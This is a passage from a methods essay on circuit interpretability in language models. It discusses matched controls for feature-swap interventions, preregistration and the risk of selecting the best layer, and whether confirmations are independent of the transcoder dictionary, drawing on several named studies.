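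Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the strict criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits serve as a positive control, showing that the tests can detect a circuit known to exist.

Later work found that sparse coding also needs baselines. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders can get similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights. A good score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Birardi and Paulo designed their matched controls partly in response, to tie the labels in attribution graphs to causal effects.

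### Matched controls on 2,762 swaps

Of the studies described here, Birardi and Paulo's makes the most extensive use of matched controls on attribution graphs. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. The questions they used all require two steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

Their method, probe prompting, labels features automatically. A language model writes short prompts, usually four or five, that resemble the original but vary its concepts. Fixed rules then classify each feature by where it is active. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph looked like a detector for the word "is". In the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labelled it "Say (capital)". The researchers adjusted the rules on pilot circuits and froze them before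 the main experiment.

To swap one answer for another, the researchers multiplied the original answer's features by −2 and the target answer's features by 20. They let attention change in response, so the outcome was less predetermined than it would have been with attention frozen. However, they added the changes to the residual stream at each downstream layer, which can count a CLT feature's effect more than once.

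The swap experiments used two controls. The random control used randomly selected features, with the same number and distribution across layers as the chosen features. The influence control ignored labels and used the most influential features in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the chosen features. In every condition, a swap counted as a success if the new answer, or a recognisable part of it, appeared in the model's continuation.

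| Success rate (%) | US capitals | Book authors | Company founders | Painters' first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 2,450 | 90 | 132 | 90 |
| Chosen features, fixed settings | 31.4 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 4.4 |
| Random features, fixed settings | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chosen features, best result per pair | 72.8 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 18.9 |
| Random features, best result per pair | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
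| Influence control, after strength search | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The chosen features did better in every domain, but the evidence for painters is weak. The influence control covered only 56 of the 90 painting pairs. On those, the chosen features succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.23$).

The headline figure of 72.8% also depends on a search. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo divided the chosen features into input, intermediate-step and answer features, tried all seven combinations, and kept the best result. If the swap still failed, they searched for a better intervention strength.

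The controls received the strength search but not the seven combinations. The random control had three independent draws per pair, and the influence control had a single set of features. Leaving out the combinations matters because they produced most of the improvement. On US capitals, choosing the best combination for each pair raised success from 31.4% to 69.8%, while the strength search added only 3 points. Using the same combination, state and capital features, for every pair gave 43.6%.

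The extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap on US capitals. Even if each of seven random attempts succeeded on 4.6% of pairs, and no two succeeded on the same pair, together they would succeed on 32% of pairs, less than half of 69.8%. This assumes that smaller random sets work no better than the full ones.

The 4.6% success rate for a single random draw is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% reported for the best of three draws with a strength search. Keeping the best of several attempts cannot lower the success rate if the scoring is the same. Another table in the paper gives 0.2% before the search, which would fit the 0.7%. The chosen features do far better whichever figure is right, but the size of their advantage under fixed settings is uncertain.

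A smaller experiment by Birardi and Paulo comes closer to giving a control the same search as the real intervention. They used Dallas as the target throughout and tried to change the answer for each of the 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with automatic labels and for 38 with labels assigned by a person. When they shuffled the human labels among the same features and ran the full search, including the seven combinations, they had no successes. Extra attempts alone were evidently not enough to produce a success here, although the experiment had only one target and each attempt amplified few features.

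An earlier version of the influence control tried the seven combinations and succeeded for 63 to 82% of the states, depending on the number of features. Without the combinations, the same sets succeeded for only 2 to 12%. Birardi and Paulo call the earlier version unfair because it used their labels to divide up the features. That is a good reason to discard it as a label-free control, but the rerun removed both the labels and the extra attempts, so either could explain the drop. A better control would divide the influential features into three groups at random and try the same seven combinations.

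Both controls differ from the chosen features in more than their labels. The random features may have less influence on the output, and the influence control uses substantially fewer features. Birardi and Paulo also don't report matching the features' activations or the size of the change each intervention makes to the residual stream. The random interventions removed the original answer so often that their effect can't have been negligible, but a stricter control would match the number of features, their layers, their influence and the size of the change together.

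Even a perfect matched control would mainly show that the labels identify features with specific effects. Some of the chosen features directly promote the new answer, so amplifying them gives little evidence of how the model normally reaches that answer. Birardi and Paulo therefore do not claim to have fully identified the mechanism.

Their results for separate kinds of features are better evidence about the intermediate step. On US capitals, changing only the state features produced the new capital in 24.1% of swaps, compared with 19.8% for the capital features alone. On books, changing only the book features produced the new author in 63.3% of swaps, compared with 10.0% for the author features alone. If the swaps succeeded by directly promoting the answer, changing the author features should have worked more often.

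## Keeping exploration and confirmation separate

Birardi and Paulo's success rate on US capitals more than doubled when they kept the best of seven feature combinations for each pair. Some of the rise probably came from better features and some from having more chances to succeed, and the two effects are hard to separate afterwards. The same problem arises whenever researchers adjust an experiment while watching its result.

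### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Exploratory analysis looks for a hypothesis in the data. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis with a decision rule, both of which the researcher fixed before seeing the result. The distinction owes much to the statistician John Tukey, who compared exploration to detective work and confirmation to a trial. Researchers can follow any lead while exploring, but treating every lead as proven would produce many false conclusions.

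In 2012, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that researchers should call an analysis confirmatory only if they had planned it before seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but the replications did so only 36% of the time. Vaccaro attributes much of this kind of failure to flexible choices about data and analysis, which can produce false positives even when researchers are honest.

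A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. That rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Someone who would have switched to another layer after a disappointing result has a higher false positive rate, even if the first layer gave a significant result and they never switched.

Circular analysis is the extreme case, in which a researcher uses the same data to select an effect and to test it. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the problem in 2009. Suppose a researcher scans a brain, picks out the spots that responded most to faces, and reports how strongly those spots responded to faces in the same scan. The response will look strong even if the scan is pure noise, because the researcher picked the spots that responded most. A circuit researcher makes the same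 mistake by intervening at every layer, picking the layer with the largest effect, and presenting that effect as confirmation.

Using an attribution graph to choose features is not circular in the same way. Researchers compute the graph from an ordinary run of the model, then measure how the model responds to a change. Except for the direct effects that constrained patching guarantees, the response could have contradicted the graph.

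### What counts as new data

Repeating the same intervention on the same prompt gives the same scores, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a researcher who wants fresh data has to change something about the experiment.

A new intervention on the same prompt can be enough to test a hypothesis. The first time a researcher inhibits "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, the result is new evidence, because the graph was built without it. Once the researcher uses that result to choose a layer or redraw a group, it becomes part of the exploration. Swapping in "California" afterwards still tests something new, but the test is less independent because the researcher already knows which settings make this part of the model respond.

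New prompts are better for checking settings that someone chose by trial and error. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped antonym features for synonym features in English, French and Chinese, they injected the synonym features at six times their normal activation, although about four times was enough to switch the answer in all three languages. A researcher could turn this into a confirmatory test by choosing the strength on the English prompt and applying it unchanged to the French and Chinese prompts.

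This only works if the researcher has a rule for finding the right features on the new prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that different prompts may activate different subsets of a group of related features. A researcher who regroups the features by hand for every prompt has another chance each time to make the result fit the hypothesis.

A prediction that also holds in another model supports a broader claim, but a failure is harder to interpret. The new model needs its own dictionary, labels and groups, so a failed prediction could mean that the model uses a different mechanism or that the researcher chose the wrong features. Mazur and colleagues repeated two of their analyses of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] on two other generators. They reproduced both results on FLUX.1[dev], but only the direction of the results on SD3.5-medium.

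Results on new prompts and new models don't directly test a claim about a single prompt. If the claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, a successful intervention on a Chicago prompt doesn't establish it, because the model could reach the answer differently for each city. The researcher can instead use the other cities to choose the intervention's layer and strength, and run it on the Dallas prompt last. The Dallas result is then new data, from settings that weren't chosen to make the intervention work on that prompt.

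### Choices open to a circuit researcher

Between the first prompt and the published figure, a researcher makes a series of choices that could each affect the result. The two Anthropic papers are fairly open about how their researchers made them:

| Choice | What Anthropic's researchers did |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Looked for prompts that revealed an interesting mechanism |
| Labels and groups | Fixed both before measuring the effects of interventions |
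| Layer | Typically tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect |
| Strength | Adjusted it by experiment, often beyond a feature's normal range |
| Outcome | Compared results with the graph, without formally preregistering hypotheses |
| Cases to publish | Chose examples in which tracing had worked |

Fixing the groups first was a safeguard. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features by the text that activates them, sometimes by the tokens they promote and sometimes by their connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. This flexibility makes it easy to adjust a group after a disappointing result. Suppose a group has six equally active features. After an intervention, five fall to 20% of their original activity and the sixth doubles, so the group as a whole falls to 50%. A researcher who then decides that the sixth feature never belonged in the group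 can report a fall to 20%, and could probably find a plausible justification in the feature's top examples.

The prompts Ameisen and colleagues used while developing their technique include the acronym prompt and the Michael Jordan prompt, two of the paper's main case studies. These examples are fine as demonstrations, but they can't show how well the method works on prompts that did not influence its design. For their general measurements of graph quality, the researchers used a separate random sample of 260 prompts.

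Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and selection also affects how to read that figure. A team might trace 100 prompts, find 25 of the graphs satisfying, and test the mechanism in each. If 15 pass and the team publishes only those, every case in the paper is a success, but the success rate is 60% among the mechanisms tested and 15% among the prompts traced.

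Lindsey and colleagues avoided at least part of this problem. They tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case as interesting, so that the results would not affect which cases they chose. They also reported their failed prediction about Michael Jordan. But the quarter measures how often they found a graph satisfying, not how often a satisfying graph would pass a test, and a researcher may find a tidy mechanism more satisfying than a messy but more accurate one.

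With 18 layers, five intervention strengths and three ways of measuring the outcome, a researcher can run 270 versions of one experiment on one prompt. Vaccaro studied the same problem in behavioural experiments that treat language models as participants. In a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to let an earlier number influence an estimate, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment. A researcher could have picked versions from three different models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

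Vaccaro considers such experiments especially vulnerable because they involve many defensible choices and each attempt takes very little effort. Interventions on a model's internals share both properties. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a researcher can find some details of a mechanism, such as its layer or token position, by testing every possibility automatically. That's a good way to find a hypothesis, but testing more possibilities also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance.

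### Choosing the layer by its effect

The risk from choosing a layer is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a group of features has no special role in producing the answer. At each of 18 layers, a researcher intervenes on this group and on 19 matched random groups, and counts a success if the chosen group has the largest effect of the 20. Each layer then has a 5% chance of a false success. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

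$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

The 18-layer research model's CLT has 17 layers, which gives a 58% chance of at least one false positive. With either 17 or 18 layers, a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one would find an apparent effect more than half the time, even if the features do nothing special.

The true risk is lower because results at different layers are correlated. Constrained patching changes a range of layers, and a range that ends at layer 9 shares most of its changes with one that ends at layer 10. If all 18 results always agreed, trying every layer would amount to a single test, and the risk would stay at 5%. If they behaved like six independent tests, the risk would be about 26%.

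One correction is to demand stronger evidence at each layer. A threshold of 0.28% (5% divided by 18) keeps the overall risk below 5% however the layers are correlated, but to meet it the chosen group must beat 359 random groups at a single layer. Another correction is to give each random group the same search, which needs only 19 random groups and accounts for the correlation automatically. The researcher tries every layer for the chosen group and the 19 random ones, keeps each group's best result, and checks whether the chosen group's best is the highest.

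Picking the best layer also exaggerates the size of the effect. Let $\theta_\ell$ be the true average effect at layer $\ell$. On a set of development prompts $A$, the researcher measures

$$\hat{\theta}^{A}_\ell = \theta_\ell + \varepsilon^{A}_\ell$$

where $\varepsilon^{A}_\ell$ is the error from having only a limited number of prompts. The researcher then picks the layer $\ell^*$ with the largest measured effect. That layer probably has a large true effect, a lucky error, or both, so $\hat{\theta}^{A}_{\ell^*}$ is too high on average.

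Say there are 20 development prompts, the true effect is zero at every layer, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The average at each layer then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ logits. The largest of 18 independent, normally distributed errors is about 1.8 standard errors on average, so the best layer will appear to have an effect of about 0.4 logits.

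Now the researcher measures the effect at $\ell^*$ on 20 other prompts, the set $B$. The choice of layer did not depend on these prompts, so the new error is as likely to be negative as positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\theta}^{B}_{\ell^*} \,\middle|\, \ell^*\right] = \theta_{\ell^*}$$

In this example, the expected result falls from 0.4 to its true value of zero. A 5% test on set $B$ has a 5% false positive rate, regardless of how many layers the researcher tried on set $A$ or how the layers are correlated. However, only half the prompts contribute to the final estimate.

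The two sets must really be separate. If set $B$ contains the same cities as set $A$ in slightly different sentences, the errors may be nearly the same in both, and some of the bias will remain. Splitting by state would be safer than splitting by wording.

Researchers have a good reason to try several layers, because constrained patching hides a different part of the effect depending on where the range ends. Sometimes they can instead use the graph to set the layer, with a rule such as always ending the range just before the first layer of the group they expect to respond. Ameisen and colleagues used a fixed rule for the range in their test of feature-to-feature influence, so they did not raise the correlation of 0.72 by choosing the best layer for each feature.

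### A workable protocol

Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting the data. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents that also covers earlier exploratory work, including how many prompts the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers can test fifteen versions of a prompt before choosing one, but readers need to know about all fifteen.

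For a claim about how a model answers questions like the Dallas prompt, a protocol could look like this:

1. The researcher explores freely and keeps a log of the prompts traced, the graphs inspected and every intervention tried, including those that did nothing.
2. The researcher divides the states other than California into 24 for development and 25 for testing, and does not run any interventions on the test states.
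3. On the development states, the researcher chooses a rule for selecting features, a range of layers and a strength, and then freezes all three.
4. The researcher writes down a prediction. Replacing each test state's features with the California ones should make "Sacramento" the most likely next token for at least 15 of the 25 states, while matched random features should do so for at most two. Fewer than eight successes would count against the hypothesis, and any other result would be unclear.
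5. The researcher runs the test once and reports the result for every state, including any where the selection rule found no features.

The failure condition in step 4 does the most to keep exploration and confirmation separate. Without it, a researcher with nine successes could call them partial support, and one with four could say that the mechanism operates in some states. Both claims might be true, but they would be new hypotheses that need their own tests.

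A researcher may discover during the test that they chose a setting badly. Vaccaro allows for this with staged designs, in which the researcher states in advance what they will do if a pilot goes wrong. In this example, the researcher could plan to halve the strength if the intervention produces incoherent text for more than a fifth of the development states. Other departures from the plan are acceptable as long as the researcher discloses and explains them.

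The test above involves only swaps to California, so it would not show that swaps to other states work. To make the broader claim, the researcher would have to list the other target states in advance and report the results for all of them.

### Two studies that report their search

Mazur and colleagues published an unusually informative account of their search. For their case studies of image generation, they inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 attribution graphs, looking at 50 to 100 nodes in each, or roughly 7,500 to 15,000 nodes in total. At about 40 minutes per graph on one H100 processor, the graphs alone would have taken around 100 hours, which is a modest amount of computing for a search of this size.

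With so many nodes, some graphs will fit a neat explanation by chance. The researchers therefore kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, regardless of whether an intervention later succeeded. This rule does not inflate the success rate of the interventions, although the kept graphs are still not typical of what the method produces. It also covers only the choice of graphs, so separate rules are needed for choosing the strength of an intervention and the prompts used to test it.

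Judgments of the outcomes also needed protection from bias, because someone has to decide whether an image changed as predicted. For ten of the experiments, annotators saw pairs of images generated from the same random seed, one with the intervention and one without. They did not know which was which, and they chose from answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Five experiments had three annotators each, who mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The other five had only one annotator, although a vision-language model later labelled all ten.

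Merin (2026) went further by preregistering most of the studies in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. The paper marks the exceptions as exploratory or post hoc, and an appendix lists the status of every analysis. Merin studied, without using attribution graphs, whether a language model computes an intermediate value that it never writes down, such as the sum of two numbers that it needs for a later step.

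One of Merin's tests, called a clamp, replaces the part of the model's internal state that seems to carry the value with the same part from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The value counts as used if the clamp changes at least 10 percentage points more answers than a random replacement does, with a confidence interval above zero. It counts as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Any other result counts as unclear.

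These thresholds mattered for Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. The clamp changed the answer in 4% of cases and a random replacement in 0.3%. By Merin's rule, this difference of 3.7 points leaves unresolved whether the model uses the value. Without the rule, it would have been easy to conclude that it does because the clamp was 13 times as effective as the control.

Merin had to change another test partway through. It was meant to show whether a model's state follows the operation in the problem, representing a sum for addition and a difference for subtraction, or just mixes the two numbers in a way that makes both results readable. Merin first tried the test on a positive control, a point where Qwen2.5-7B was about to write down a value it had just computed, but the test failed to detect that value.

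An exploratory analysis found the reason. At that point, a probe could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99 to 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the right function from the others. Merin designed a new version of the test based on how much of the variation in the model's state each candidate explains, and set its threshold using 420 synthetic datasets that mixed the numbers without computing the value. Merin then froze the test and ran it on new controls. It detected the computed value in both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and gave no false positives on 420 new synthetic datasets.

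Reusing the failed control to validate the new version would have been circular, because Merin had designed the new version to fix that failure. The new controls could have failed too.

The paper also reports two choices that Merin made after seeing results. One of the planned control models solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%, so Merin replaced it with Mistral-7B. Merin also ran the positive controls for the clamp only after the main experiments had failed to find a value that the model used. Neither choice seems very damaging, because the replaced model failed a check on its arithmetic rather than the test under validation, and the late controls could have shown that the clamp was useless. Readers can judge this only because Merin reported the order of events.

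Preregistration did not guarantee that the test measured the right thing. In small transformers trained from scratch, the new version of the test detected the value wherever it was present, including places where the model didn't use it. A researcher could therefore follow the plan exactly and still wrongly conclude from a positive result that the model used the value.

### The case against strict separation

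Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as existence proofs. One good example is enough to show that a model can reason in two steps, no matter how many prompts the researcher tried before finding it. But the example has to be genuine, so a confirmatory test is still needed if the researcher selected the settings.

Trying many settings weakens a result less when the prediction was specific. Suppose an irrelevant intervention on the Dallas prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing "Sacramento" at any given setting. If a researcher tries ten strengths at each of 18 layers, the chance that at least one of the 180 settings produces "Sacramento" by accident is at most 1.8%. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per setting, it could be as high as 18%. If the prediction is only that "Austin" becomes less likely, a search of this size will almost certainly find a setting that works, even though the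 intervention is irrelevant. So the California swap would still be good evidence after a fair amount of undisclosed searching, but many of the inhibition results would not.

A more serious objection is that researchers learn about a mechanism by testing a hypothesis, finding it partly wrong, correcting it and testing again. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own work this way and call interpretability a field still looking for the right concepts. A plan written too early would commit researchers to carefully testing a bad hypothesis.

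The protocol still allows this kind of refinement, as long as the researcher tests the final hypothesis on data that played no part in the corrections. Merin's second test followed this process. The practical limit is the supply of new data. A researcher can write any number of new addition problems, but there are only 50 state capitals, and after a few rounds none of them will be new.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have had a similar debate. In 2021, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for NLP research, partly to discourage fishing for results and partly to help negative findings get published. Anders Søgaard and colleagues replied in 2023 with a dialogue that set out both sides. They worried, among other things, that preregistration might push the field towards confirmatory work and that researchers might write their plans after they knew the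 results.

Vaccaro answers the first worry by arguing that preregistration allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. A surprising result reported as exploratory and then confirmed in a registered study is more credible than one that researchers claim to have predicted. This seems right in principle, but in practice it depends on reviewers. If they take "exploratory" to mean "weak", researchers will have a reason to avoid the label, which would do more harm in a field that depends on discovering unexpected mechanisms than in most others.

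The second worry is harder to dismiss for circuit research because an intervention can take seconds, and nobody else can tell whether a researcher ran it before writing the plan. Vaccaro's template asks for the history of pilot tests, which discourages lying but doesn't prevent it. A colleague could provide a stronger safeguard by writing the test prompts after the researcher has submitted the plan. The researcher could not have tried those prompts in advance, even if they had run the intervention on others.

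Some critics think the low cost makes the whole exercise unnecessary, since anyone can rerun an experiment if its result looks suspicious. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment takes a dollar and 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the same low cost makes a hidden search easy, and that rerunning the final version of an experiment only shows that the final version works.

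In 2020, the psychologist Mark Rubin argued more generally that readers don't need to know what researchers originally planned if they can judge the finished work on its merits. Whether a hypothesis is true doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. To judge the work, readers need a clear rationale for the hypothesis, public data and code, and evidence that the conclusion holds up under other reasonable analyses.

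Circuit researchers who work with open models could meet Rubin's conditions quite well. They could publish the effect at every layer and at a range of strengths, for both the chosen features and matched random ones. Readers would then see whether the result depends on a lucky choice of layer and strength, and anyone who doubted it could rerun the interventions on Gemma-2-2b with public transcoders. This may be more useful than registering a single layer and strength in advance, since that setting could itself be a poor choice.

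The argument is much weaker for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has published interactive graphs for its case studies, but the model's weights are private, so people outside the company can't repeat the interventions or try the layers the researchers left out. They have to rely on Anthropic's description of the search, and a time-stamped plan would let them check part of it.

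## Whether the confirmation is independent of the tool

Researchers usually run the intervention with the same dictionary that produced the graph. If that dictionary misrepresents the model, planning the test in advance doesn't correct it. How much this weakens the evidence from a successful intervention depends on which errors can carry over from the graph to the test.

### The argument for dependence

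The argument that the test depends on the tool has three premises:

1. The dictionary defines the features, so a researcher can only propose mechanisms made of those features.
2. The dictionary supplies the directions for steering. To suppress "Texas", the researcher changes the model along the decoder vectors that training gave to the "Texas" features.
3. The dictionary often supplies the measurement as well. To find out whether "say Austin" weakened, the researcher applies the encoders of those features to the altered model.

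A single error can therefore affect both the hypothesis and its test, and the test may succeed because of the error.

The first premise is mostly true, but it matters less than it seems to. Researchers can define the input tokens and outputs without a dictionary, and they regroup features by hand when a dictionary divides a concept too finely. A missing feature makes the account incomplete but doesn't necessarily make the test succeed, and large error nodes are some indication that features are missing.

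The second premise holds for the Dallas, acronym and addition experiments. However, a decoder vector is also a direction in the original model's activity, and the later layers may not respond to it as predicted. If training had produced a meaningless vector for "California", injecting it would be very unlikely to make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento".

The third premise is true of only some measurements, since reading the model's output doesn't require an encoder. Researchers who measure other features have an extra reason for caution. Ameisen and colleagues found that many pairs of features have strong fixed connections for no apparent reason, a problem they call interference. When they checked 1,000 sampled features from the 18-layer model on about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections linked features that were never active together. Such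 a connection may never have an effect on ordinary text, but it can when researchers inject a feature, because the injection activates that feature in a context where it is normally off. A later feature may then become more active through a connection the model doesn't normally use.

### What the model's output can rule out

The best reply to the argument is that the intervention's result comes from the original model and could have contradicted the graph. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point about the Dallas experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If the replacement model misrepresented the original computation, they argue, it would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. They conclude that the test keeps some independence but doesn't fully solve the problem, because "the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder".

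Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the experiment, regard effects on the output as the most important validation. This is compatible with Šekrst and Geld's position. Lindsey and colleagues were ranking the available measurements, while Šekrst and Geld ask what doubt remains after the best one is used.

Part of Šekrst and Geld's criticism rests on a loose definition of faithfulness. They write that researchers consider a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, but Ameisen and colleagues require the two models to respond alike to interventions, which is much harder to achieve. A weaker form of the criticism still holds, because two different mechanisms could respond alike to every intervention anyone has tried.

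Šekrst and Geld also claim that the Dallas test would have refuted an incorrect explanation, which overstates what the test can do. Suppose that in the original model, a feature A in layer 1 affects the answer through an intermediate step B. Neurons in layer 4 compute B from A, and neurons in layer 6 read B and add 3 to the answer's score. The CLT has no feature for B. Its feature for A writes to the outputs of layers 4 and 6, so the graph connects A directly to the answer.

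A researcher ablates A. If the patching range runs through layer 6, the experiment removes what A's feature writes there, and the score falls by 3. If the range ends at layer 3, the original neurons in layer 4 lose their input, B disappears, and the score again falls by 3. Both results match the graph, even though it omits B. The researcher would need another method to find B, such as a probe between layers 4 and 6.

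Whether the output reveals an error therefore depends on the kind of error:

| Error in the dictionary | Would the output reveal it after an intervention? |
|---|---|
| A feature's direction has no real role in the model | Usually, because the predicted answer would not appear |
| One feature combines two things that the model keeps separate | Only if the hypothesis predicts different answers for the two |
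| One feature skips an intermediate step | Often not, because the final effect can be the same |
| A parallel mechanism has no feature | Only if that mechanism changes the size or kind of effect |

An intervention's output may also fit more than one label. Philosophers of mental content call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. When several things can cause the same state, its causes alone don't determine which of them it represents. In Šekrst and Geld's example, an internal state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. If changing that internal state makes the model answer "Sacramento", the result fits the Texas reading well, but it would also fit an internal state that represents only "cities whose capital is Austin". To separate these readings, a researcher could make the same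 change on a question about something else, such as the governor of the city's state.

### Degrees of independence

Šekrst and Geld require that an independent check be able to refute the explanation, and that it rest on something the explanation cannot shape. Following earlier work on faithfulness, they treat the result as a matter of degree, so that an explanation earns credit in proportion to the predictions it gets right. Independence comes in degrees too, because a check can share some parts of the original analysis and replace others:

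| Check | What it replaces | What it usually still shares with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the output instead of other features | The encoders used for measurement | Steering directions, labels and units |
| Repeating the work with another dictionary | The particular features and their directions | The assumption that sparse features are the right units, and the way people label them |
| Using a method without a dictionary | All the learned features | The choice of what to look for |
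| Predicting new behaviour | Any access to the model's internals | The hypothesis itself |

Several methods work without a dictionary. Activation patching would copy the model's activity at a chosen layer and position from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt, but it copies everything the model represents there, so it can't separate the state from the city. A researcher could instead train a probe to identify the state, though a probe can detect information that the model never uses. A third option is a supervised subspace, a small set of directions found by training on labelled examples to change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find directions that change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

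A behavioural prediction avoids all these problems, but many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It is most useful when the competing explanations predict different answers.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, so one check is to train it again with a different random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this for sparse autoencoders in 2025. When they trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

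That figure is too low to treat one training run as a catalogue of the model's parts. Its implications for circuits are less clear. One dictionary might have Texas features for law, history and sport, while another has Texas features for cities, food and weather. Few of the features would match, but both dictionaries would give a researcher a "Texas" group, and swapping either group for its Californian counterpart might produce "Sacramento". Testing the hypothesis therefore means comparing the groups and their effects. Even if every feature matched, both dictionaries could be wrong, because the training objective might favour the same shortcut each time.

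Changing the type of dictionary is a broader test than changing the seed. Training favours skipping steps to different degrees in cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, and researchers using the two on the MIT licence prompt arrived at different theories. On addition, Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and their 18-layer model, although those in the smaller model were less precise. This makes it unlikely that the families are an accident of one training run. But the same team used the same type of cross-layer transcoder both times, so a bias in the method could have affected both results.

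### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we should have more confidence in a result if several independent methods lead to it, a property he called robustness. He also warned that the methods may only appear to be independent. In one of his examples, a series of mathematical models in biology made natural selection between groups look weak. Their agreement was less convincing than it seemed, because the models shared simplifying assumptions that were unfavourable to group selection.

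Ian Hacking made a related argument about microscopes. Biologists could see the same arrangement of small dense bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Agreement between two electron microscopes of the same design would be much weaker evidence that the bodies are real.

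A simple calculation shows how much a shared flaw matters. Let $s$ be the probability that a flaw common to all the methods makes every one of them confirm a false hypothesis. If that flaw is absent, let each method do so independently with probability $q$. The probability that all $n$ methods wrongly agree is then

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^{\,n}$$

Suppose each method has a 20% chance of a false confirmation. With no shared flaw, two methods would wrongly agree 4% of the time, and three would wrongly agree 0.8% of the time. If half of the 20% comes from a shared flaw, so that $s = 0.1$ and $q = 0.11$, two methods would wrongly agree about 11% of the time. Adding more methods with the same flaw would never bring the risk below 10%.

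Nobody knows the value of $s$ for two interpretability methods, but researchers can often identify what the methods have in common.

### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good case for comparison because other researchers studied it without a CLT, including in two studies that Ameisen and colleagues discuss. Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", in which some units respond to the numbers being added and others to the result, with varying precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw that the vectors representing integers vary periodically as the numbers increase, and found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. When they kept only the activity in these subspaces, the model could still do much of the task.

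The CLT account shares two important parts with these accounts: an approximate size and a separately handled last digit (the remainder after division by 10). The three methods also have different weaknesses. A sparsity penalty can't have created the pattern in the neurons, because nobody trained them with a dictionary. A search for periodic structure may exaggerate how periodic the computation is, but it doesn't influence which features a CLT learns. The agreement is therefore evidence that language models tend to add in this way.

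The outside work is weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku in particular, because Haiku's weights are private and the outside researchers worked with other models. The analyses also weren't entirely separate. Ameisen and colleagues adopted Nikankin and colleagues' way of plotting each unit's response to every pair of numbers, and they knew the earlier account when they labelled their features by hand. The plots limit how far expectation could have influenced the labels, since each plot shows a feature's response to all 10,000 sums.

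The accounts differ in some details. Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which periodic functions can't describe. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that Kantamneni and Tegmark's approximation misses something here. They also concede that some of their own less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artefacts.

The largest difference from the earlier account is in the intermediate step, where Ameisen and colleagues add what they call lookup table features, such as "_6 + _9". Some intermediate step must exist, because neither a neuron nor a CLT feature can detect a general sum directly from the two numbers, but it need not be a table of digit pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest a "Clock" algorithm, which adds the numbers as though turning the hands of several clocks and could supply the step instead. The journal citation experiment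 supports digit pairs, but it used the CLT's own "_6 + _9" feature.

The model's ordinary mistakes could provide a test that doesn't rely on features. The 18-layer model gets 98.6% of these sums right, which would leave about 140 errors in 10,000. If it computes the last digit and the approximate size separately, many of its wrong answers should still have one of the two right. Wrong answers chosen at random would have the correct last digit only about a tenth of the time. A strong pattern of this kind would support separate paths, but it wouldn't show whether lookup table features produce the digit.

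### Testing earlier conjectures about attention

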